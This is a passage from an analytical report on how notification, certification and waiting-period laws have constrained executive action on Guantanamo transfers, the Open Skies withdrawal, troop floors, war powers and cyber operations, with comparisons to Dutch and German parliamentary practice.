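Transfers at the end of Obama's presidency suggest that certification was not the main obstacle. The Long War Journal's *Estimated number of Guantanamo recidivists continues to rise* (2016) gave a total of 693 transfers in September 2016, and the total was 729 when Obama left office in January 2017. At least 36 transfers therefore took place under the restored rule within a few months. Obama wanted to close the prison before his term ended, and his Secretary of Defense signed the certifications. Human Rights First counts one transfer in Donald Trump's first term, when the law was much the same but the president wanted to keep the prison open.

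Certification probably did delay transfers between 2011 and 2013, when the president was putting less effort into them. A review process that Obama set up in March 2011 gradually cleared more prisoners for release, which may also explain part of the later speed. The counts don't show how much each cause contributed, but they do show that a determined president could move prisoners quickly with the rule in force.

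### Five prisoners for one soldier

On 31 May 2014 the administration sent five Guantanamo prisoners to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier held by the Taliban. Section 1035 required the Secretary to notify eight committees at least 30 days earlier, with a detailed statement of his reasons. He dated his letters 31 May. Committee leaders heard by phone that day or the next and received the letters on 2 June.

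Congress had backed the notice requirement with a spending condition. Section 8111 of the 2014 defense appropriations act barred the Pentagon from using its funds for a transfer "except in accordance with section 1035". GAO's *Department of Defense--Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (2014) found that the department broke section 8111 when it spent $988,400 from an Army account on the exchange. Because Congress had not made that money available for the purpose, the spending also violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend more than Congress has provided.

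The Pentagon replied that the transfer was lawful because the Secretary had made the required determination about risk, and nothing in section 1035 made a transfer unlawful for lack of notice. GAO rejected this because section 8111 required compliance with all of section 1035, and the Pentagon's interpretation would have made the notice requirement meaningless. The Pentagon's argument would have been considerably harder to answer without section 8111, and no similar spending condition backs the autonomy mandates.

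The department also argued that notice would have interfered with the president's constitutional duty to protect American lives abroad. GAO took no position because it does not judge whether statutes are constitutional. The argument has some force, since a leak during a 30-day wait could have ended the deal or endangered Bergdahl. But that risk better justifies a short or secret notice than telling the committees nothing until the day of the exchange.

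The finding had little effect. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had acted lawfully, "a judgment shared by the Justice Department", according to The Spokesman-Review's *GAO lawyer*. Congress kept the looser transfer rules in the next NDAA (FY2015) and tightened them only a year later.

### Leaving the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 members fly unarmed planes over one another's territory to observe military activity. Any member could leave by giving six months' notice. In 2019 the Trump administration was considering leaving, on the grounds that Russia was breaking the treaty and learning more from the flights than the United States was.

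The House voted to bar the Pentagon from spending money on withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty unless the Secretaries of State and Defense certified certain conditions. The Justice Department objected that only the president could decide to leave a treaty. In the final FY2020 NDAA, Congress replaced the spending ban with section 1234, which required the two secretaries to notify the defense and foreign affairs committees at least 120 days before the United States notified the treaty's members of its withdrawal. They also had to state that leaving was in the country's best interests and that they had consulted the other members. Air Force Times' *Open Skies Treaty to get protections even as Trump considers an exit* (2019) described the rule as a victory for Nebraska's members of Congress, who had also sought money for the American observation planes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.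 Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* reports that Congress provided $41.5 million for the planes, but the Pentagon halted the spending early in 2020.

The 120 days mattered because of the presidential election. Anderson and Vaddi calculated in *When Can the President Withdraw From the Open Skies Treaty?* (April 2020) that if the administration began the process that month and obeyed section 1234, it could not complete the withdrawal until February 2021, when a new president might be in office and could reverse the decision.

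The administration did not wait the required 120 days. On 22 May 2020 the two secretaries sent Congress both statements that section 1234 required, and the United States notified the treaty's members the same day. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November, two months before Joe Biden's inauguration. With the 120-day wait, it would have taken effect around 19 March 2021, and Biden would have had eight weeks to cancel it. He might have let it proceed anyway, since his administration decided in 2021 not to rejoin. But canceling a pending notice would have been much easier than rejoining. Lawfare warned that if a president could rejoin using the Senate's original consent, presidents might revive other lapsed treaties without a new vote.

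### Was the waiting period unconstitutional?

The legal basis for not waiting came from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding. The office advised the White House before the withdrawal and set out its reasoning four months later in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). The opinion first concludes that section 1234 was a true report-and-wait rule, so under its terms the president could not leave early. Because Congress had given the duty to the two secretaries, the section could have been read to require only that they do their best with whatever warning the president gave them. The office rejected that reading because the president must see that subordinates obey the law.

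The office then argued that Congress could not impose such a rule. In its view, only the president speaks for the United States to other governments and carries out its treaties. Giving notice of withdrawal involves both, it reasoned, so the president also decides when to give notice. The office relied heavily on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded in their passports. The Court held that only the president can recognize foreign states, partly because the country must speak with one voice. The office thought the same was true of leaving a treaty, and it knew of no case in which Congress had kept the country in a treaty against a president's wishes.

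The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021) points to several weaknesses. Delaying a message may not be the same as making the president contradict himself, as the law in the passport case did. The Court in that case also declined to accept the government's claim to exclusive power over diplomatic relations, and no court has held that Congress is powerless over treaty withdrawal. Jack Goldsmith, in Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, adds a precedent from 1986, when Congress ordered the Secretary of State to end an air services agreement with South Africa. The Reagan administration complained that the order was unconstitutional but obeyed it.

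The 2020 opinion also seems to be the first public claim that Congress may not restrict treaty withdrawal at all. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), earlier administrations had said that a president could withdraw from a treaty unilaterally if Congress had not restricted withdrawal. Some scholars reject even that older position. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that presidents have no general power to end treaties on their own.

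The weakest step in the opinion is probably its inference that because the president delivers the decision, the president also gets to make it. Few people dispute that the president must be the one to tell other governments that the United States is leaving, but that doesn't settle who may decide to leave, or when. Section 1234 had a weakness too. It told the secretaries to send a notification but never expressly forbade withdrawal until they had done so. Anderson and Vaddi noticed this gap and expected judges to use it to avoid a ruling. The administration's own lawyers read the section as more binding than the section's sympathizers thought a court would, and then declared it unconstitutional.

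The chairmen of two House committees wrote to the secretaries on the day of the notice, calling the withdrawal a violation of section 1234, according to Schoenberger's *Engel and Smith Cite Violation of Section 1234 of NDAA in Letter*. Congress as a whole took no formal action, but in 2023 it passed a much stricter law for NATO. Under that law, the president may not leave the alliance without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, may not spend money on leaving, and must notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days beforehand. As of February 2026 the Justice Department had not withdrawn its opinion, so a president who wanted to leave NATO could still rely on it.

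### Troops in Europe and South Korea

Section 1249 of the FY2026 NDAA bars the Pentagon from reducing American forces in Europe below 76,000 "for longer than a 45-day period" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NDAA draft would limit Pentagon's ability to reduce European presence*, 2025). After that, the Secretary of Defense and the leadership of European Command must justify the reduction to Congress, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Congress wants to stop Trump troop withdrawal from Europe*. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that large cuts would require extensive consultation with Congress and NATO allies, and that the bill barred the Pentagon from removing equipment worth more than $500,000.

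The same law sets a floor of 28,500 American troops in South Korea. The Pentagon may not spend money to go below it, or to finish handing wartime command of the two countries' combined forces to a South Korean officer, unless the Secretary gives Congress an assessment and certifies that the change is in America's interest. The Blaze's *Congress seeks to bar Trump admin from withdrawing troops from Europe* quotes the wording.

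The United States had roughly 80,000 troops in Europe in 2026, so the Pentagon could remove about 4,000 before reaching the floor. In May the administration ordered 5,000 out of Germany after a quarrel with Chancellor Friedrich Merz over the war with Iran, and Trump said he would be "cutting a lot further", Euronews (2026) reported. A few weeks later he said he would send 5,000 more to Poland, according to NOTUS. The floor applies to Europe as a whole, so moving troops from Germany to Poland doesn't breach it. No assessment or certification is publicly known, but the Pentagon may not have been required to submit one.

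A larger test seemed likely in the autumn. Stewart (2026), in *Exclusive-Pentagon's NATO review preparing troop options for Hegseth by November 6*, described a six-month review that allies feared would lead to deep cuts. By September the options were to withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 troops. Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) noted that the 76,000 floor restricted only fiscal 2026 funds, which ran out on 30 September. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026), people familiar with the plans in mid-November expected a cut of only about 5,000 and said the administration was pleased that NATO allies were spending more on defense.

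A cut of 5,000 would leave about 75,000 troops, very close to the floor. This may be a case of anticipated reaction, since officials who wanted to avoid a fight with Congress would choose a cut of about this size. The Washington Examiner's *House NDAA safeguards troop withdrawals* reports that a House draft of the FY2027 NDAA would keep both floors, which would give officials more reason to do so. But the number alone is weak evidence, because Congress had set the floor close to the existing total and any small cut would end up near it. The people who described the plan also gave a different reason.

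In August, Trump ordered the Pentagon to "substantially reduce" joint military exercises with South Korea, which the troop floor does not cover (Pitas, Lawder and Kim, 2026, *Trump orders Pentagon to cut back military exercises with South Korea*). Lawmakers from both parties objected (Han, 2026, *US lawmakers push back against Trump's move to cut Korea drills*). Nothing suggests that Trump chose to cut exercises because the law protected troop numbers, but the order could weaken the alliance without triggering the certification.

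### Why the executive waited in some cases

| Rule | Notice or limit | What officials had to state | Tied to funds | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detainee notice, 2009 | 15 days | The risk of release | Yes | In Jawad's case, officials waited |
| Detainee certification, 2011–2013 | 30 days | The receiving country met set conditions | Yes | Few transfers, partly for other reasons |
| Bergdahl exchange, 2014 | 30 days | Precautions reduced the risk, and the transfer served national security | Yes | Determination made, no wait |
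| Open Skies, 2020 | 120 days | Leaving was in the national interest, and other members had been consulted | No | Statements made, no wait |
| European troop floor, 2026 | 45 days below 76,000 | Justification to Congress | Yes, for one year's funds | No clear test |

A required signature seems to restrain officials more when it commits them to a claim that events could disprove. A Secretary who certifies that another country will control a former prisoner may have to answer for it later. ODNI publishes how many transferred prisoners return to terrorism, and by October 2024 it had confirmed 15 of the 207 transferred since 22 January 2009. The Open Skies statement carried no risk for the two secretaries, who only had to say that their own president's policy was in the national interest.

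The funding condition did not stop the Bergdahl exchange, but it allowed GAO to identify a violation and put a dollar amount on it. Critics of the Open Skies withdrawal had no comparable finding to cite. A spending ban might not have prevented that withdrawal either, because a diplomatic note costs almost nothing to send. Moving thousands of soldiers and their families is expensive and takes months, so a spending condition has more effect on such a move.

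Both breaches also involved a deadline and a result that Congress could not easily undo. The administration thought a 30-day wait would endanger Bergdahl, and a 120-day wait would have let the next president decide whether to leave the treaty. Once the prisoners were in Qatar and the United States was out of the treaty, a late notice could not help Congress stop either action. Troop cuts are easier to reverse. Trump announced in 2020 that he would withdraw about 9,500 troops from Germany, and Biden halted the plan the next year.

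Three cases can't establish these explanations, which should be tested on others. Urgency, presidential priority and irreversibility appeared together in both breaches, so we can't tell which mattered most. All the events took place under Obama and Trump. The sample is also skewed toward breaches, because ignoring a notice requirement leads to a scandal and a legal opinion, while a notice sent 30 days in advance is usually just filed. The executive may well obey such rules most of the time.

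If Congress required the Pentagon to wait before waiving the review of an autonomous weapon, the waiver would resemble the Bergdahl exchange more than the treaty withdrawal. The only ground for a waiver is urgent military need, so officials could always argue that soldiers might die during the delay. A waiting period for changes to Directive 3000.09 would be easier to defend, because a policy revision is seldom urgent and can be reversed later. The Open Skies opinion would also give officials limited help in challenging such a rule, because revising the directive involves no communication with a foreign government and the Constitution expressly lets Congress make rules for the armed forces.

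## Do after-the-fact notices restrain war and cyber policy?

Like the autonomy mandates, some other laws let the executive act first and tell Congress soon afterward. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, the oldest of these dealing with military force, covers sending troops into combat. Two sections of the FY2018 NDAA cover risky cyber operations and changes to the government's rules for using force. Presidents have mostly sent the war notices, and the cyber notices are too secret to check. These laws have made administrations put their legal arguments in writing, where critics could attack them, but it is hard to find an operation that a notice stopped.

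### The 48-hour report and the 60-day limit

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto, after he had bombed Cambodia in secret. If Congress has not declared war, the resolution requires the president to report to it within 48 hours of sending forces into actual or imminent hostilities. The same deadline applies when he sends troops equipped for combat into a foreign country or substantially enlarges a force already there. He must explain why he acted, on what legal authority, and how long he expects the operation to last.

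Once the president reports actual or imminent hostilities, he must also end them within 60 days unless Congress authorizes the fighting, though he can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. If he reports airstrikes on 3 June, for example, they must end by 2 August. The next report is not due until early December, so the deadline could pass without the president having to tell Congress whether the strikes had stopped.

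The 1973 law also let Congress order a withdrawal at any time by concurrent resolution. Most lawyers think the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against the legislative veto invalidated that power, leaving Congress with joint resolutions, which the president can veto.

### One report in 105

Bridgeman (2020), in *War Powers Resolution Reporting*, analyzed all 105 unclassified 48-hour reports that presidents had filed by the end of 2019. Only one named the clause that starts the clock. Gerald Ford cited it in 1975, when he reported the rescue of an American ship, the Mayaguez, from Cambodian forces. Bridgeman's researchers judged from the wording that another 37 reports had also started the clock, even under the executive branch's narrow definition of hostilities. The total had passed 120 by July 2025, and Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Methodology* still describes citations of specific clauses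 as rare. (The center, at New York University, maintains the database.)

A president can't stop the 60-day clock by leaving out the clause, because the clock also runs from the date when a report was due, but the omission makes the start date easier to dispute. In 17 of the 38 cases the dispute never arose, because the fighting was over within two days. In 19 of the other 21, the president said only that the operation would last until the mission was complete. Bridgeman accepts that after 48 hours nobody may know how long an operation will last, but she notes that the Pentagon generally makes such calculations and so should know more than it tells Congress.

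Administrations have also argued about what counts as hostilities. Ford's lawyers said the word meant American units actively exchanging fire with an enemy. In 2011 Barack Obama's lawyers argued that the bombing of Libya didn't count because the mission, the danger to Americans, the risk of escalation and the means were all limited. Ronald Reagan split a series of clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 into six reports. In the last three he described the incident as closed, so that a later clash would start a new 60-day period.

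### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 American forces killed eleven people when they destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. President Trump reported the strike to Congress two days later. In October the Senate voted 48–51 against taking up a resolution to stop such attacks. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day period ended in early November, and the strikes continued.

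The Justice Department told lawmakers that the campaign did not amount to hostilities, largely because drones launched from distant ships put no Americans in danger. A month earlier, the administration had told Congress in a separate notice that the country was in an armed conflict with the drug cartels. Lawyers can define the two terms differently, but the statements seem inconsistent, and critics could compare them because the administration had to explain itself to Congress twice.

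Under this definition, hostilities exist only when Americans are in danger, so a military that replaces crews with machines will trigger the 60-day limit less often. An administration could let uncrewed boats sink enemy vessels for months and maintain that the limit never applied. Bridgeman had already warned that remotely piloted drones and cyber operations could avoid the law's triggers.

### The Iran war

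The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump reported the strikes on 2 March without naming the clause, but the Reiss Center on Law and Security infers from his description that the strikes triggered it (*Report 20260302A*, 2026). The 60-day period ended on 1 May, according to CBS News.

A ceasefire had begun on 7 April, though the US Navy was still blockading Iran. On 30 April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that a ceasefire paused or stopped the clock. NOTUS reported that several Republican senators wanted the administration to make that argument more formally. On 1 May Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated" (quoted in Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"*, 2026). Semafor, in *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push by telling Congress war is over*, interpreted the letter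 as confirming that he planned to restart the clock if fighting resumed.

Katherine Yon Ebright of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told Fortune (2026) that nothing in the law suggests the clock can pause. An article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argued that continuing American operations were hostilities even under the executive's flawed definition. In a letter to Trump published by the Office of Senator Kaine and the Office of Senator Kelly (2026), senators made a similar argument about the blockade and asked him to release the Justice Department opinion behind his claim.

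The May letter is probably the law's most visible effect on the administration's conduct. Trump had to state in writing that the fighting was over, which gave him some reason to keep the ceasefire. But the letter is weak evidence of restraint, because he had ordered the ceasefire more than three weeks before the deadline and also had negotiations to protect.

The Senate had already rejected seven joint resolutions, and the House had rejected two concurrent resolutions. *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026) attributes Congress's later shift to the war's unpopularity, the missed deadline, and Republican incumbents' primary losses to challengers Trump had backed.

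| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Senate | Bring a joint resolution out of committee | Passed 50–47 |
| 3 June | House | Concurrent resolution to end the war | Passed 215–208 |
| 23 June | Senate | The same concurrent resolution | Passed 50–48 |
| 24 June | Senate | Procedural vote on a joint resolution | Rejected |
| 23 July | House | Another resolution to end the war | Passed 214–208 |
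| 23 July | Senate | A similar resolution | Rejected 47–49 |
| 24 September | Senate | Advance a further resolution | Rejected 49–50 |

The June vote was the first time both chambers had passed a concurrent resolution under the 1973 procedure. It passed narrowly because two Republican senators were absent, according to Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026). ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that the White House said the resolution had "no significance". Trump met angrily with Senate Republicans the next day, and the Senate then rejected the version that could have become law. Two Republicans who switched said they wanted to give the administration room to negotiate.

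In *H.Con.Res.86 Is a Binding Directive Under the War Powers Resolution & Constitution*, the advocacy group Demand Progress objected to news reports that called the concurrent resolution symbolic, pointing out that no court has decided whether such a resolution binds the president. Courts may never rule on the question, because they have generally avoided such disputes for decades, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War* explains.

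American forces struck Iran again on 26 and 28 June, three and five days after the resolution passed. The resolution allowed forces to defend the United States and its partners from imminent attack, and Trump described the 26 June strikes as defensive, so he did not plainly defy it. But there is no sign that the resolution changed the operation. On 7 July he ordered a larger wave of strikes, and three days later he declared the ceasefire over. Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) reported that the July notice suggested open-ended operations. Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) reported that the airstrikes were still going on at the time of the 23 July votes.

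Trump kept sending reports throughout. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *War Powers Resolution Reporting Project* lists three from the summer, dated 12 June, 29 June and 10 July. Each came three days after the first strike it described, so all three appear to have been slightly late. Like Reagan's reports on the earlier clashes with Iran, each presented the fighting as a response to a recent incident. If the July report restarted the clock, the new deadline was about 8 September. More than two weeks after that, senators were still voting on whether to end the war, and the measure failed by one vote, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026).

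Timing helps explain why Congress struggled to act. In January Senator Todd Young, a Republican, supported requiring authorization for further military action in Venezuela. In March he opposed a similar limit on the Iran war, arguing that restricting the president during a conflict would increase the danger. When notice comes after the first strike, Congress can decide only whether to stop a war already under way, and a member who would have voted against starting it may reasonably hesitate to stop it.

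### Notices about cyber operations

Section 395 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* also requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". Such an operation targets a country or foreign terrorist group that the United States is not openly fighting, and carries at least a medium risk on one of several measures, including collateral damage, political retaliation and unwanted detection. The Secretary can report other operations that he considers important enough. Covert actions are exempt, as are training exercises to which all the affected countries consent.

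If a military unit disables a server in a country at peace with the United States, the Pentagon need not notify the committees within 48 hours as long as planners rate every risk as low and the Secretary doesn't choose to report it. The Pentagon's own rating therefore helps determine whether a requirement applies, much as its decision to call a weapon semi-autonomous does. Another provision, published by GovInfo, partly fills this gap by requiring quarterly briefings to the committees on military cyber operations, including clandestine ones.

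The definition of hostilities also affects which cyber operations must be reported. While the United States was openly fighting Iran, cyber operations against Iran fell outside the 48-hour rule. Trump's declaration that the hostilities were over could have let the administration escape the war powers clock, but it should also have brought risky cyber operations back under the 48-hour rule. Outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon applied the rule this way, because they don't see the notices.

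Congress has twice revised the definition of a sensitive operation. In 2019 it extended the rule to defensive operations inside the Pentagon's own networks and required a signature on some notices about leaked operations, and in 2021 it rewrote the definition entirely. The committees evidently noticed what the rule left out, but the revisions changed only what Congress would learn, not what the military could do.

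A neighboring section on cyber weapons requires a quarterly summary of the military's legal reviews, and notice within 48 hours after the military uses an approved cyber weapon. Under the autonomy mandates, the committees should learn that officials have approved an autonomous drone for use, but nobody is required to tell them when troops have used it.

### The memorandum Congress could not read

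Notices about individual operations did not give Congress the policy behind them. In August 2018 Trump signed a classified memorandum, NSPM-13, that loosened the approval rules for offensive cyber operations. Under Obama's 2012 directive, departments other than Defense had a large say in such operations, many of which needed the president's approval. NSPM-13 let the president delegate more of these decisions to the Secretary of Defense.

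The White House refused to show the memorandum to the committees that oversee the military, though members of both parties asked for it. In December 2019 Congress used the FY2020 NDAA to order the president to let the defense committees read all such memoranda on military cyber operations within 30 days. Members got to read it early in 2020, about a year and a half after Trump signed it.

Congress therefore won access to NSPM-13, but this did not visibly change the policy. Trump kept the delegation for the rest of his term, and the Biden administration reviewed it in 2022 and left the Pentagon with most of its authority. Congress may have liked the policy, since it passed a law affirming the military's power to conduct clandestine cyber operations in the same month that Trump signed the memorandum. Its committees could support the policy and still want to read it, and the dispute looks more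 like a fight about Congress's right to know than an attempt to slow the operations.

If the committees had seen the memorandum in draft, they might have pressed for narrower delegation. Advance notice of a rule can coexist with later notice of an operation, as it does in the cyber statute, which requires the Secretary to tell the committees at least 14 days before changing the procedures for sending cyber notices. But the Pentagon can wait until 30 days after changing its policy on autonomous weapons to report the change.

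### Changes to the rules for using force

Section 1264 of the FY2018 NDAA is the closest model for the section 251 briefing on changes to Directive 3000.09. Section 1264 covers the legal and policy rules the executive sets for itself, such as who counts as a lawful target and who must approve a strike outside a war zone. The U.S. Code's *Report on and notice of changes* requires the president to notify Congress within 30 days after changing these rules and give the "legal, factual, and policy justification".

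The law also originally required one general report. In 2019, Congress made this a yearly report, due each 1 March. The amendment, published on GovInfo, requires the president to release the unclassified part to the public when he sends the report to Congress. That part must list the year's changes and the reasons for them. Section 251 has no such requirement.

The known reports show uneven compliance. The Trump administration sent the first in March 2018, disclosing that American troops in Niger had fought under the 2001 law authorizing force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. Trump sent another report on 16 October 2020, according to the White House's *Unclassified Annex Notification on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2021). If this was the report due that March, it was more than seven months late.

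Joe Biden set interim rules on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, requiring White House approval for most strikes outside war zones. Trump had left those approvals to commanders. Biden clarified the rules on 19 February. The White House notice of the change is dated 4 April online, 74 days after Biden set the rules and 44 days after he clarified them. Congress may have received the notice earlier, so it is unclear whether it was late.

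Biden's permanent policy followed in 2022. That November, he sent Congress an unclassified notice with a classified annex. *Letter to Certain Congressional Committees* (Biden, 2022) states that the annex contained the policy memorandum itself, so the committees could read the rules without another law like the one they had needed to see the cyber memorandum. On a broad reading, section 1264 had already required notice of the cyber memorandum, since the section covers national security operations related to the use of force, but the administration evidently did not read it that way.

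Enclosing the memorandum was good reporting practice, but section 1264 did not bring about the policy. Biden had tightened the rules on his first day, before he owed Congress any notice, and Trump had loosened them after his own election. It is also hard to find a hearing, spending ban or law that resulted from any of these notices. Congress wanted more of them, because it made the report yearly and public. Outsiders cannot tell whether committee staff used the notices in private negotiations.

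### Lawyers, records and later laws

Supporters of these duties can argue that someone has to write down a legal basis before an official signs a notice, and the war reports offer some support. All but two of the 105 identified a domestic legal authority, and 61 also indicated a basis in international law, which the statute doesn't require. But legal review can lead to a better excuse rather than a narrower operation. In 2014, with the deadline approaching on 8 October, the Obama administration switched to arguing that the 2001 authorization covered its airstrikes against the Islamic State. Bridgeman leaves open whether the law was working properly or the deadline encouraged a president to stretch an old statute.

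The public record is a stronger benefit. The database's founder writes in Just Security that the reporting duty is arguably the most practically useful part of the War Powers Resolution today. Without unclassified reports, nobody could have shown how rarely presidents name the clause or compared Trump's letters with the strikes that followed. Section 1264 reports create a thinner record because they arrive irregularly and leave important details in annexes. The cyber notices give outsiders almost no record, though they may be useful to the few staff who can read them.

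Supporters can also point to later laws. Anderson recounts that after Congress failed to override Trump's veto of a resolution on the war in Yemen, the same coalition put limits on some activities into annual defense bills that Trump needed to sign. This is the best example of a war powers fight leading to a binding restriction. The expedited votes helped build the coalition. But presidents never filed a 48-hour report on refueling Saudi warplanes, one of the activities Congress was trying to stop, because they did not think the law required it, and Congress learned about the refueling in other ways.

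Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, concludes more harshly that the 1973 law has failed as a restraint and works mainly as a "minimal reporting framework". The Iran war fits that description better than the earlier record did. Between the Vietnam War and 2019, presidents got authorization from Congress before starting each major war, perhaps partly because of the clock, though Bridgeman's data could not establish this. Trump fought Iran on his own constitutional authority, and by late July the war had killed 18 American service members.

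Reporting can even strengthen the president's legal position. The executive branch's lawyers rely heavily on past practice, and argue that Congress has accepted a presidential power if it knew about repeated uses and did not object. In 97 of the 105 war reports, presidents claimed that they could act on constitutional authority alone. Later presidents who want to do the same can cite each report that Congress ignored as a precedent. Anderson argues that formal opposition from Congress should likewise weigh against the president, even when it lacks the force of law, and might make a court more willing to hear a case. By that reasoning, the June resolution has some legal value, but only because majorities in both chambers voted for it.

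## Do notification duties bind more in parliamentary systems?

In a parliamentary system, a government needs the support, or at least the tolerance, of a legislative majority to stay in office. An American president can ignore a waiting period and keep his job, as Donald Trump did over the Open Skies Treaty, whereas a Dutch prime minister who defies parliament over a troop deployment may lose hers or his. If notification duties restrain executives mainly because legislators can act on what they are told, a loosely worded duty should constrain a Dutch government more than a strict one constrains an American president. The Dutch record largely supports this, and the clearest concessions came from a government short of votes. The British record is more mixed, and the British government owes Parliament less information about autonomous weapons than the US executive owes Congress.

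### The Dutch duty to inform

Since 2000, Article 100 of the Dutch constitution has required the government to inform parliament before deploying forces to maintain or promote the international legal order. The article does not specify how far in advance, give parliament a vote or set a penalty for noncompliance. The government can inform parliament afterward if it has compelling reasons, such as the need to keep a rescue secret.

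The article grew out of a 1994 proposal by a member of parliament, Eimert van Middelkoop, for a formal right of consent, which the government rejected on constitutional grounds. The Advisory Council on International Affairs' *Deployment of Rapid Reaction Forces* (2015) concludes that the lower house still has a "de facto right of consent". The council, which advises the Dutch government, thought it unlikely that a cabinet would ignore a vote against a mission. As a last resort, the house can remove the cabinet.

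Ministers still refuse to put this into law. In written answers published as the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2014) of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, they argued that the decision and the full responsibility for it belong to the government. But they added that the government always seeks the broadest possible support in parliament and had never used the exception for compelling reasons.

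Like the American autonomy mandates, the duty has gaps because much depends on how officials classify a deployment. It covers only military units, so in 2013 the cabinet sent individual soldiers to a training mission in Somalia without an Article 100 letter. It also doesn't cover the defense of the Netherlands or its allies. When the government sent Patriot air-defense missiles to Turkey in 2012, it treated the mission as allied defense and wrote a letter of two and a half pages, which one opposition member called too cursory. In 2014 the cabinet promised to follow the full procedure whenever a mission had mixed purposes, although no court or statute required it to.

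### Finding the votes for Kunduz

In February 2010 the Dutch cabinet collapsed because Labour, a coalition partner, would not extend the combat mission in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, and the troops left that year. The government fell before parliament could vote on an extension. The plan failed because the coalition needed Labour, whether or not the cabinet sent parliament a notification letter.

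By April 2010, 80 of the 150 members of the lower house backed a proposal from the green party GroenLinks and the liberal D66 to send a police training mission, according to DutchNews' *Parliament backs Afghanistan police mission, Labour still opposed* (2010). The next government, under Mark Rutte, proposed such a mission in Kunduz. Rutte's two coalition parties held only 52 seats, 24 short of a majority, and the party that normally kept them in power opposed the plan.

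The government therefore changed the mission. RFE/RL reported that it promised to lengthen the training from six weeks to 18 and to add lessons on human rights. It also agreed to seek a written guarantee from Kabul that the police it trained would not take part in military action (DW's *Mission approved* (2011)). On 27 January 2011, a day after members asked for more detail, ministers sent a supplementary letter stressing that the mission was entirely civilian (Tweede Kamer's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2011)). A slim majority approved the deployment of 545 people early on 28 January.

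GroenLinks kept some leverage after the vote. In April its leader, Jolande Sap, threatened to withdraw support because NATO had limited the basic course to six weeks and the party had insisted on at least eight (DutchNews' *GroenLinks warns cabinet over Kunduz mission* (2011)). The party relented after NATO made new commitments on the length and nature of the training (DutchNews' *Afghan police mission to go ahead* (2011)). But the Socialist Party argued that the government was far from meeting the conditions (SP's *Kunduz* (2011)).

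Kunduz is good evidence that notice can change a plan, because the concessions were specific and the government made them to get votes it lacked. It is also a favorable case, because GroenLinks had already proposed a mission of this kind and wanted to agree. A cabinet with its own majority of 80 seats could probably have sent the same Article 100 letter and conceded much less.

Timing also mattered, because Article 100 requires the government to inform parliament "in advance", which gave the smaller parties time to use their votes. If the government had been allowed to write 30 days after the trainers left, as it would be under the American waiver rule, GroenLinks could have demanded their return but could hardly have redesigned the mission.

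### A frigate already at sea

The Dutch government had much less need to bargain in March 2026. France asked it to let the frigate *Evertsen*, already sailing with a French aircraft carrier, help defend Cyprus against Iranian drones and missiles. The cabinet sent a short notification on 4 March and a full letter on 9 March. The letter, *Artikel 100-inzet in de Middellandse Zee* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), described the mission's purpose, legal basis, chain of command and risks, including the danger to civilians. It estimated that the mission would cost an extra €2.5 million and probably end in early April.

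Members had a technical briefing on 10 March and debated the mission on 11 March. The Tweede Kamer's *Artikel 100-inzet in de Middellandse Zee* records twelve parties and groups supporting the mission. Opponents proposed two motions, one against sending the ship and one to stop it from defending American equipment used in the war on Iran. Ministers advised against both. One opponent wished the crew a good journey because he expected a majority to support the mission, and another noted that the crew were already on their way.

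The members still gained something. The cabinet's letter had promised to limit information-sharing to the countries in the carrier group, and GroenLinks–Labour, by then a joint party, said it mattered that the ship would share intelligence only within the fleet. In May, answering questions from the Socialists in the Senate, ministers disclosed that NATO also received the ship's picture of nearby air traffic (Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026)). They denied that this had helped any offensive operation. The sharing still seems to have gone beyond what the cabinet promised, and it came to light only because senators asked. In their answer, ministers were already describing the deployment in the past tense.

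### German consent by silence

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house, to send armed forces on missions abroad, so notifying it is not enough. Under the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005, the government's request must state the mission's purpose, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, duration and cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but can't amend it, according to the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz (2012).

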